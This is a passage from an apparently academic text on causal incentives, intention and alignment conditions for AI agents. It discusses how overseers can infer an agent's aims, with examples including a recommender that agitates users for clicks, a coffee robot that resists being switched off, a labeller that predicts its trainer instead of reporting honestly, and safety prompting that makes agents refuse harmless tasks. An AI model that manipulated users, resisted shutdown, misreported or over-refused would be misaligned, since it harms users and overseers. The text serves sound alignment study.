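| More appealing provoking posts | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Only provoking posts gain | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Either is enough | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | no | yes | no |

The subtractive version seems right when agitation helps the recommender only if it shows provoking posts. The recommender would switch to plain posts if provoking posts left users calm, so agitation is part of its reason for choosing provoking posts. The additive version misses this reason because agitation doesn't help a recommender that shows plain posts.

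The verdict on the more appealing posts also depends on how we draw the graph, even if the posts and users stay the same. The calculation assumes a direct arrow from the decision to clicks for the posts' direct appeal. If we instead give appeal its own node, plain posts with the appeal and agitation of provoking ones would bring 5 + 4 = 9 clicks. Neither change is enough alone, since plain posts would bring 5 clicks with only the appeal changed and 7 with only the agitation changed. The two variables therefore form a minimal set, like a pair of Alice's reasons for giving, and the recommender now counts as intending the agitation. The verdict under the subtractive version changes too.

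Unlike an ICI, intention concerns only the policy the agent actually follows. The salesperson who could either meet a target or get it waived had no ICI on the waiver. But a salesperson who persuades the manager to waive the target intends the waiver, relative to doing nothing, because if the waiver had been guaranteed, they would not have needed to act.

Intention can also detect influence spread over several variables. The agent that sends the same request by email and by text message has no ICI on either message alone, but it has both additive and subtractive intent on each. The intent is additive because, if the email were certain to arrive, sending nothing would do just as well. It is also subtractive because the two messages form a minimal set, since the agent fails only if it loses both.

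### One criterion for several notions

Despite these differences, the same graphical criterion applies to ICIs and to intention. Ward and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits intention on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Carey extends the result to subtractive intent.

If there is no such path, then setting $X$ to the value it would have under another policy does not change utility, as in the proof for ICIs. $X$ can therefore never belong to a minimal set, which rules out both kinds of intent.

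If the graph has such a path, the copying model from that proof has both kinds of intent as well as an ICI. If $X$ were 1 despite a choice of 0, utility would be 1, so there is additive intent. If $X$ were 0 despite a choice of 1, utility would be 0, so there is subtractive intent. The criterion is therefore the same for all three notions, even though other models with the same graph have only one or two of them, as the table shows. The designers of a real recommender would need to know the click counts to find out which of the three it has.

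### The problem of closeness

According to the *doctrine of double effect*, an action with a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends only the good effects, does not use the bad one as a means, and does enough good to outweigh it. The doctrine is supposed to condemn a terror bomber, who kills civilians to make the enemy surrender, more severely than a pilot who bombs a factory and foresees the same number of deaths. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*, because the deaths seem too close to what the bomber intends to count as unintended.

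On the causal accounts, the bomber intends the deaths. Suppose surrender is worth 10 and carrying out the raid reduces the payoff by 1. In the natural model, the raid causes deaths, the deaths cause the civilians to seem dead, and this causes the surrender. If the deaths were certain without a raid, the enemy would surrender anyway, and the bomber would do better to stay at home, for a payoff of 10 rather than 9. The bomber also intends the civilians to seem dead, since that alone would have been enough for surrender, but this is compatible with intending the deaths.

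Bennett's conclusion would follow if the raid made people seem dead whether or not they died. Deaths without a raid would then achieve nothing, and the bomber would not intend the deaths. Which model is right depends on whether the enemy would still have believed the civilians were dead if they had survived the raid, and normally it would not have.

The loop trolley is harder, because the man's body stops the trolley whether he lives or dies. When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for the collision and the death, they agree with the earlier account that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If they use a single variable for both, the agent counts as intending his death. They consider the single variable appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

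This makes the verdict on intent depend on how finely the agent distinguishes events. An agent that can distinguish a collision from the death that follows will intend fewer harms than one that can't, even when both make the same choice for the same reward. A principal would have little reason to consider the first agent safer.

### Indirect intent

The definitions so far cover *direct* intent. Criminal law also recognises *indirect* or *oblique* intent, which covers some side effects. Ashton uses the standard example of a plane owner who blows up the plane in flight to collect the insurance. The owner does not want to kill the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury may infer an intention to kill if death or serious harm was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

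Ashton adds such a category to the accounts of 2015 and 2018. Given a confidence threshold $C$ below 1 and a directly intended outcome $Z = z$, an agent that follows $\pi$ indirectly intends a separate outcome $X = x$ if

$$P_\pi(X = x) > C \quad \text{or} \quad P_\pi(X = x \mid Z = z) > C.$$

The definition uses a conditional probability to cover cases where the bomb is unreliable. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But the owner collects the insurance only if the plane explodes, which also kills the passengers, so the owner indirectly intended their deaths.

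These conditions do not refer to the agent's utility, so a court could apply them without knowing what the agent wanted. But they do not require the action to make a difference, so anything almost certain to happen whatever the agent did would satisfy them, unless we add that the action must cause it.

The recommender whose provoking posts are more appealing indirectly intends to agitate its users, because provoking posts always agitate them. So does a recommender whose objective ignores agitation, if it shows provoking posts for their direct appeal. The agent in the loop case indirectly intends the man's death, which is more plausible than saying it has no intent to kill him. But the man on the ordinary side track is equally certain to die, so indirect intent cannot distinguish the two cases as defenders of double effect want. Ashton notes that a surgeon who must injure a patient to save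 them may also have indirect, or even direct, intent to injure. The law needs other doctrines, such as necessity, to excuse the surgeon.

### Requirements for algorithms

Ashton's companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), draws twelve requirements from the law. An agent can intend a result only if it is or could be aware of the result, is free to do otherwise, acts, causes the result by acting, and foresees that it will do so. A directly intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means, and it indirectly intends side effects that are extremely likely. It can intend the results of future actions only if it is committed to those actions. Courts should judge causes and risks by the agent's own beliefs, and judge its intentions as they were when it acted. Intention does not depend on success,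 so a plane owner whose bomb is a fake supplied by the police still intends to destroy the plane.

Ward and colleagues condense the list to seven points and argue that their definition satisfies all of them except the one about side effects, since they define only direct intent. It is less clear that the definition satisfies the requirement about means. In the model where only provoking posts gain from agitation, the recommender intends to get 6 clicks and cannot get them without agitating the user. Yet it has no additive intent on agitation, nor does it intend agitation under Ward and colleagues' definition.

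Ashton's own definition of direct intent is much broader. It requires a free choice, knowledge, foreseeable causation and an aim, which may be explicit or implicit. An agent has an implicit aim if it could have chosen an action that was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this condition makes Bob's destruction of Alice's car directly intended, since he could have left the garage alone. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting what courts do when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking, but it means that indirect intent covers few cases that direct intent doesn't already cover.

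Courts have sometimes avoided the question by examining a human's intention instead. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after another firm's software failed. Because the program was deterministic, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what its programmer knew and intended when writing it. Ashton points out that this reasoning may not extend to programs that learn their behaviour.

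In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can attribute intent to AI systems without deciding whether the systems have minds. In their view, courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent was never simply a report on someone's mental state. If they are right, we have to judge a definition of intent for algorithms partly by who gets blamed under it. That would count against a purely direct definition, which would excuse Bob for what happened to Alice's car.

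## Inferring intention from behaviour

The definitions of intention in the previous section use the agent's utility function and model of the world. An overseer usually knows neither, but can often change the agent's circumstances and watch what it does. If the recommender shows provoking posts because they agitate users, it should stop showing them once users are certain to be agitated anyway.

### Policy oracles and behavioural intention

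Ward and colleagues represent an adaptive agent as a *policy oracle*, a function $\Gamma$ that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each intervention on its environment. In the unaltered model $\mathcal{M}$, the agent follows $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. The model can leave out the utility nodes, since the overseer may not know what the agent values.

The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in a setting $\mathbf{e}$ if there is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ containing $\mathbf{O}$, with a set of settings for each variable, such that

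$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}),$$

and the policy would not change with fewer variables or fewer settings. The settings chosen for the variables in $\mathbf{O}$ must include $\mathbf{e}$. The subscript means the same as in the definition of subjective intention.

If users are agitated whatever they see, the original recommender switches to plain posts, because these then get 7 clicks and provoking posts get 6. Someone who sees the switch can conclude that the recommender intended to agitate users, without knowing that it values clicks. When the provoking posts are the more appealing ones, which get 9 clicks, the recommender does not switch, so by this test it has no intention to agitate.

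The agent has to know about the change. This recommender observes nothing about its users, so it would behave the same way if an engineer secretly agitated them. To learn what the oracle would return, the overseer has to tell the agent about the change or retrain it.

### When the two kinds of intention coincide

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximizes expected utility under every intervention. It must also prefer $\pi$ to a baseline policy $\hat\pi$ only when $\pi$ brings strictly more utility.

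Suppose fixing the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$ makes the agent switch from $\pi$ to $\hat\pi$. Following $\pi$ would still yield as much as before, because the outcomes are fixed at the values $\pi$ would have produced. Since the agent is robustly optimal, $\hat\pi$ must now yield at least as much as $\pi$, which is the condition for subjective intention.

Conversely, if $\hat\pi$ yields strictly more once the outcomes are fixed, $\pi$ is no longer optimal and the agent has to switch. If the two policies tie, we need the assumption about strict gain to conclude that the agent returns to the baseline.

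Such a tie occurs in the model where users click 6 times if the posts are provoking or the users are agitated for any reason. Once agitation is certain, both kinds of post get 6 clicks, so a robustly optimal recommender could keep showing provoking posts, and the overseer would then miss its intention to agitate.

Real agents may break ties for reasons unrelated to their task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text. One maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

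Without the stronger assumption of robust optimality, a system can have behavioural intentions merely because it reacts to interventions. Suppose a recommender's software crashes whenever all its users are agitated, and a backup program then shows plain posts. The recommender would meet the test for having intended the agitation.

The mazes also show how a real agent can fall short of this assumption. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. So the model had mostly been fetching the key to get through the door, but an overseer who watched only one run in which it picked up the unneeded key would have concluded otherwise.

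### What robust agents must have learned

The overseer intervenes on the real environment, but an agent's intentions depend on its own model of that environment. Ward and colleagues argue that a capable agent's model should roughly match the real environment, citing a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024).

The lawn from the background section illustrates the theorem. It is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. An agent guesses whether the lawn is healthy and gets 1 for a correct guess. An observer who doesn't know the probabilities turns the sprinkler on and tells the agent that, with probability $q$, someone will replace the lawn with dead turf. The lawn is then healthy with probability $0.9(1-q)$, so an optimal agent guesses "healthy" until $q$ reaches 4/9. The observer can use this switching point to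 calculate the original probability as 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9. Repeating the experiment with the sprinkler off and healthy turf instead of dead turf gives 0.1. The observer can therefore learn from the agent's guesses alone that the sprinkler raises the probability of a healthy lawn from 0.1 to 0.9.

Richens and Everitt prove that a similar procedure works in almost all models. An agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of such interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the inferred probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Any agent that stays close to optimal under all these interventions must therefore have learned a causal model, however it was built or trained.

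The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that determine its utility, which excludes the recommender. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to agents with such influence in 2025. The proof also assumes that the observer knows the utility function. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 2 for correctly guessing "unhealthy" and 1 for correctly guessing "healthy". It then switches to guessing "unhealthy" when the lawn's chance of being healthy falls to 2/3, at $q = 7/27$. An observer who thought both correct guesses had the same utility would infer an original probability of 0.675 instead of 0.9.

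Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that accept goals as instructions. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. Let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the observer can estimate $P$ with an error of at most

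$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and goals of up to 51 steps, the bound is 0.1 for an optimal agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. An agent that is optimal only for one-step goals need not have learned any of these probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it.

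An overseer cannot use either theorem to learn what an agent is trying to achieve, because both take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The later theorem also shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

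### Why watching is not enough

An overseer cannot always predict an agent's response to an intervention from its past behaviour, even if the agent is optimal and knows exactly what each of its decisions does in its usual environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows why, using the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose health also depends on their blood pressure. The overseer wants to know which treatment the system will choose when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure fixed.

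Two causal models fit the system's experience equally well. In both, 40% of ordinary patients are healthy after treatment 0 and 60% after treatment 1, so the system chooses treatment 1. But the models differ once the second drug fixes blood pressure:

| Chance of health | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
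| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The overseer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so it cannot predict the system's choice. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some decisions, especially when the new circumstances were already common. But it rules out none if the system's real utility could be entirely unrelated to the one the overseer observes. The test for behavioural intention therefore requires actual interventions.

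### The CoinRun agents

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Earlier researchers trained agents on this version, then moved the coin, and found that the agents ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in many different places collected it wherever it was.

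Ward and colleagues applied their test to these results. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The agent with varied training no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

This only approximates the definition, because a coin in front of the agent is easy to get but not guaranteed. Ward and colleagues also note that they could not check every minimal set of outcomes. Still, the intervention distinguishes the aim of getting the coin from the aim of running to the end, which lead to the same behaviour in standard levels.

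### Dialogues with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They wrote a prompt, added a sentence saying that some outcome had already happened, and checked whether the reply's meaning changed.

In one dialogue, a user who may have been having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

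In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if the user had suggested an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". The test therefore identified an intended means ("monkey") as well as the intended end ("banana").

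The third case went wrong. A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated them. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Because GPT-4 refused once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it did not intend to teach the user how to make it, much as Louis did not intend to kill the uncle he failed to recognise. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood from the start, and the user's new sentence changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, they say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

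The second explanation is too large a concession, because a translator who knows what a text describes may want only to provide the translation, with the user's learning as a side effect. The main problem is that the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and mentioned C-4. A control could separate the two. If GPT-4 also refused a user who wrote "I don't know how to make C-4", the refusal would not be evidence of what it had intended. The apple was this kind of control in the banana dialogue.

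### Measuring goal-directedness

Later work asks how strongly behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose measuring how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $\mathcal{U}$. For each level of expected utility an agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent, and compare it with a uniform guess. For a single decision with $m$ options, the measure is

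$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{m}\right],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies and $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is what the agent observes.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because its behaviour is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

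We can apply the measure without knowing the agent's utility function by searching for the one that best predicts its behaviour. But this search can find the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching any of several squares, and it always went to the nearest. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

The measure can also make a means look like an end. If some variables d-separate the decision from a target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if posts could affect clicks only through agitation, the recommender would appear to pursue agitation at least as strongly as clicks, even though it values only clicks.

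Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c^*$ makes full use of the agent's capabilities. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. If random towers average 15 cm, a model that used all its measuring skill would average 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

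The researchers estimated each model's capabilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring one block. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, even with at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. These models were therefore not robustly optimal, even relative to their own abilities. The score also concerns a goal that the experimenters supplied, so it cannot reveal a goal they did not think of.

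### Diagrams drawn by the agent

Another approach is to have the agent write down its own causal model. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their task before acting. A program checked the diagram for errors such as cycles. The agents then consulted the diagram at each step and could revise it as they learned more.

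On a benchmark of risky coding tasks, agents based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, compared with 31% when a prompt told them to consider safety and 18% with a basic prompt. Some agents using the method completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission to read messages.

An overseer can inspect the diagrams, and the method evidently changes what agents do. But an agent could draw a sensible diagram and still act for reasons not shown in it, and refusal rates cannot rule this out.

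### Aims that training cannot distinguish

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that feedback on behaviour may not determine what an agent aims for. Suppose an agent labels code as correct or faulty, and an engineer rewards the labels they believe are right. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a policy that reports what the agent believes about the code earns full reward, and so does a policy that predicts what the engineer would say. The two policies give different labels only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

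The theorem shows that a training method may produce the agent that predicts the engineer if the method does not discriminate between agents that are equally capable in training. It does not establish how likely this is. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, because every robustly capable agent will then predict the engineer.

The CoinRun agents' behaviour was ambiguous in the same way, but the experimenters could move the coin and see which agent followed it. Here, the cases that would tell the agents apart are exactly those the engineer misjudges. An honest agent would call the subtly flawed code faulty, and the engineer would mark that answer wrong.

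The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the agent. In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. The probes recovered a coarse map that included the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Probes like these could help show whether an agent is pursuing a different goal or is mistaken about where it is. But the experimenters had set the goal and knew which positions to look for, whereas an overseer worried about a hidden aim would not know what to train the probes to find.

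## Does having incentives only on valued variables make an agent aligned?

Designers usually know what objective they gave an agent and roughly how its decisions can affect that objective, so they can work out which variables the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on. Even if the principal values all of these variables, the agent may not be acting in the principal's interest.

### The containment condition

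To test this idea, we add a second utility node to the diagram. $U^A$ is the agent's utility, which the agent maximizes as before, and $U^P$ is the principal's. Let $\mathbf{I}$ be the set of chance variables on which the agent has an ICI in at least one decision context, and let $\mathbf{V}$ be the set of variables that the principal values. The *containment condition* is

$$\mathbf{I} \subseteq \mathbf{V},$$

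so that every chance variable on which the agent has an ICI is one the principal values. The condition leaves out utility nodes because any agent whose decision affects its expected utility has an ICI on that utility. An agent with a reward of its own would otherwise fail automatically.

We can read "values" in two ways. On the *strict* reading, $\mathbf{V}$ contains only the parents of $U^P$, which are the things the principal cares about for their own sake. On the *broad* reading, it contains all the ancestors of $U^P$, which also include anything that can affect those things.

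Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by acquiring beans, operating an espresso machine, and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If it can't deliver the coffee without all three steps, it has an ICI on each. Suppose its owner cares only about the coffee. The robot then fails on the strict reading, because the owner doesn't want beans for their own sake. It passes on the broad reading, because every step affects whether the coffee arrives, even though one of those steps is resisting its owner's attempts to switch it off. Adding an arrow from "robot is on" to the owner's utility, to represent the owner's wish to be able to switch it off, would make the problem worse, because "robot is on" would then count as valued on the strict reading too.

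### Replacing the ICI with intention

A variant of the condition requires the principal to value every chance variable that the agent intends to affect. To see how the two versions differ, suppose the recommender's designers care only about *fit*, how well the posts suit the user's interests. Fit is 3 for plain posts and 2 for provoking ones. Fit replaces the posts' direct appeal in the model, so the number of clicks is fit plus whatever agitation adds. The table compares four recommenders that differ in their utility or in the effect of agitation. For intention, the alternative policy is to show the other kind of post. The additive and subtractive definitions of intention agree in every row.

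| Agent's utility | Posts it shows | Has an ICI on | Intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, when agitation adds 4 | Provoking | Fit and agitation | Agitation |
| Clicks, when agitation adds 0.5 | Plain | Fit and agitation | Fit |
| Clicks that a calm user would make | Plain | Fit | Fit |
| Constant | Either | Nothing | Nothing |

The original recommender, in the first row, fails both versions because its designers don't value agitation. The third recommender, which has the path-specific objective, passes both.

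The two versions give different results for the second recommender, which shows plain posts because they bring 3 clicks and provoking posts bring 2.5. It would get 3.5 clicks if its users were as agitated as provoking posts would make them, so it has an ICI on agitation and fails the first version. It passes the second because it shows plain posts even though agitation is a reason to show provoking ones.

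The salesperson who can either meet a target or have it waived is the reverse case. A salesperson who talks the manager into a waiver intends the waiver but has no ICI on it. If the employer cares only about the target, this salesperson passes the first version, which is about ICIs, but fails the second, which is about intent.

The ICI version can detect an aim that hasn't yet changed what the agent does, while the intention version explains what a particular agent did, so neither is better in every respect.

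### Ruling out dangers and defining alignment

The works that introduced these incentives use them to rule out particular dangers, and don't offer the containment condition as a definition of alignment. In the calorie paper, Everitt and colleagues ask which "information and influence points need extra protection", such as the mechanism that computes an agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove the ICI on variables they consider delicate. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to separate deception from accidentally misleading someone. For these purposes, designers need a list of things the agent should not try to control, whereas the containment condition requires a list of what it may control and rules out everything else.

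*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) calls this kind of causal analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from a given graph. The analysis does not determine whether those incentives are good.

Researchers who define alignment tend to define it in other terms. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an agent that behaves as a human wants from one that intends to do what the human wants, even if it sometimes fails through incompetence. It treats incentives as a separate problem and describes only "part of" what aligned incentives involve, such as not tampering with the objective and not disabling an off-switch. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) comes closer to the idea behind the containment condition, because it equates AI alignment with aligning agents' incentives with ours. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*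 (2026) treats alignment as a matter of the AI's bias relative to its human designer, which is a matter of degree, unlike the containment condition, which an agent either meets or does not.

### The argument premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from the condition to alignment goes roughly like this:

1. An optimal agent makes its decision because of what the decision does for its own utility.
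2. The decision affects that utility through the variables on which the agent has an ICI, so these variables explain the choice.
3. The principal values all of these variables.
4. Therefore the agent optimizes what the principal cares about.

The first premise is true of the agent in the diagram, but the real system may be a different agent. Kenton and colleagues note that anyone who draws such a diagram takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The utility node need not correspond to anything physical inside the system, as long as it predicts the system's behaviour well. A trained system may stop pursuing its training objective when circumstances change, and a diagram containing that objective would then describe the wrong agent. Promised rewards can also mislead a modeller. Su gave two language models 60 personal-assistant tasks and found that describing incentives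 in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success. A diagram with those incentives as its utility node would have predicted little about these models.

The second premise is roughly right but has two gaps. First, if an arrow runs straight from the decision to utility, as it did for direct appeal in the original recommender diagram, the agent can have a reason for its choice that involves no chance variable. Giving the reason its own node, as we did with fit, solves this. Second, an agent can have backup routes. The agent that sends the same request by email and by text has no ICI on either message alone, so it meets the criterion even if its principal values neither. We can close this gap by requiring that the agent have no ICI on any set of unvalued variables.

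Conversely, an ICI on a variable doesn't always help explain the choice. The first recommender has an ICI on fit, but fit was a reason against the posts it chose. The second premise is therefore more plausible for intention than for ICIs.

The third premise is the containment condition. The step from it to the conclusion is faulty because "cares about" changes meaning. In the premise, caring about a variable means having a utility that depends on it, whereas in the conclusion it means wanting the variable to take particular values.

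Suppose a grower wants a greenhouse at 18 degrees and has utility $-|T-18|$, where $T$ is the temperature, while the system that controls the heating has utility $-|T-24|$. The system has an ICI only on temperature, which is exactly what the grower values. All three premises hold, yet the system heats the greenhouse to 24 degrees. Containment establishes at most that the agent works through variables on which the principal's utility depends. The conclusion also requires the two utilities to rank outcomes the same way.

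The recommender's designers would have the same problem if they came to dislike agitation. Agitation would then be a parent of their utility, and so a "valued" variable on both readings. The recommender that agitates everyone would therefore pass the test, even though it failed when its designers were indifferent to agitation.

We could repair the argument by adding a premise that the agent and the principal want the same values of these variables and make the same trade-offs between them. But this premise would assume most of what the argument is meant to prove, and we couldn't establish it from the arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues write that we want agents to influence the world "in positive ways", which requires more than influencing the right variables.

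### What speaks for the condition

Despite this flaw, the condition is attractive partly because a designer can sometimes show that an agent meets it without knowing any numbers. Suppose the principal values every chance variable that lies on a directed path from the decision to the agent's utility. By the path criterion, the agent then has no ICI on any other chance variable, so containment holds in every model with that graph. The third recommender meets the condition no matter how strongly agitation affects real clicks, because no path to its score runs through agitation. Intention has the same graphical criterion, so the guarantee also holds for the version of the condition that uses intention. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers' choices about the agent and its objective often determine the relevant arrows, which makes these arrows easier to know than most causal facts.

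The condition also tests an agent's aims, whereas an ordinary audit tests its results. An auditor who saw only the posts could not tell the second recommender from the third, since both show plain posts and both give the designers a fit of 3. Suppose users change, so that agitation adds 2 clicks instead of 0.5. Provoking posts then bring 4 clicks, so the second recommender switches to them, but the third does not. The ICI version of the condition distinguishes the two recommenders before this change.

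However, results are easier to check than incentives. Carey defends a definition of safe shutdown that refers only to behaviour and its consequences, arguing that one can test it without seeing the agent's internals or assuming that the agent maximizes utility. To apply the containment condition, one has to make that assumption and know what the agent's utility is.

Finally, the original recommender, which works through agitation, fails the condition, and it would fail even if nobody had thought of agitation as a danger. The designers only have to specify what they want. This is difficult because "what a human wants" could mean several things, and Kenton and colleagues list options including a person's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, their well-being, and the values of their society. If the principal is a company that wants only clicks, agitation is an ancestor of the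 company's utility, so the recommender passes on the broad reading. That may be the right verdict about the recommender and the company, but the condition then doesn't protect users from being agitated.

### The agent with no incentives

So far we have asked only whether the agent has incentives it should not have. The recommender in the last row of the table has no incentives, because its utility is constant. Its $\mathbf{I}$ is therefore empty, and the empty set is contained in every $\mathbf{V}$. This means the recommender meets the condition for every possible principal, whether we use ICIs or intention, but it would be odd to call it aligned with all of them.

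In practice such an agent might be fairly safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, discuss a highly capable coding agent at a company that runs an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the value of its existing, human-managed operation. Even random actions would probably cause only minor disruptions, because writing a software change that the company would accept takes skill. They expect a highly capable agent that pursues a badly specified objective to do far more damage.

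The recommender is a small example that supports the comparison. If the agent with constant utility picks posts at random, average fit is 2.5, which is worse than the 3 the designers could have had but better than the 2 they get from the recommender that maximizes clicks.

But every policy is optimal for an agent with constant utility, including the one that always shows provoking posts, so the agent won't necessarily be idle or act at random. In a system as simple as this recommender, it can do harm without any skill. The agent has no reason either to harm its principal or to avoid doing so, so it can cause the unintended harm that path-specific objectives also permit.

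Carey's narrower definition of alignment has a similar problem. A chatbot is *shutdown aligned* if it is certain to shut down whenever, given what the user knows, shutting down would be better for the user than continuing. Suppose half of all users want to talk to the chatbot. A conversation is worth 1 to them and −1 to everyone else, and shutting down is worth 0. A chatbot that lets users decide freely and does as they ask has an average value of 0.5. One that is always off has a value of 0, but it is also shutdown aligned. To show that shutdown alignment forces an agent to pay attention to its user's instructions, Carey therefore assumes, among other extra conditions, that the agent does not shut down indiscriminately.

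### The coverage condition

The containment condition needs a similar supplement. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of chance variables downstream of the agent's decision, which are the ones within its reach. The *coverage condition* is

$$\mathbf{V} \cap \mathbf{R} \subseteq \mathbf{I}.$$

The agent must have an ICI on every valued variable within its reach. The restriction to $\mathbf{R}$ is necessary because no agent can have an ICI on something it cannot influence. The recommender with constant utility fails this condition because fit is valued and within its reach but does not affect its utility. The recommender that maximizes a calm user's clicks meets both conditions.

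The broad reading of "values" suits containment better than coverage. If the coffee robot could use either of two espresso machines, each certain to work, one optimal policy would skip the first machine and another would skip the second, so the robot would have no ICI on either. On the broad reading, it would fail the coverage condition even though it delivered the coffee every time. On the strict reading, it needs an ICI only on the coffee. It is therefore sensible to combine broad containment with strict coverage. The agent must then use only things that matter to the principal, at least indirectly, and must care about everything the principal wants for its own sake.

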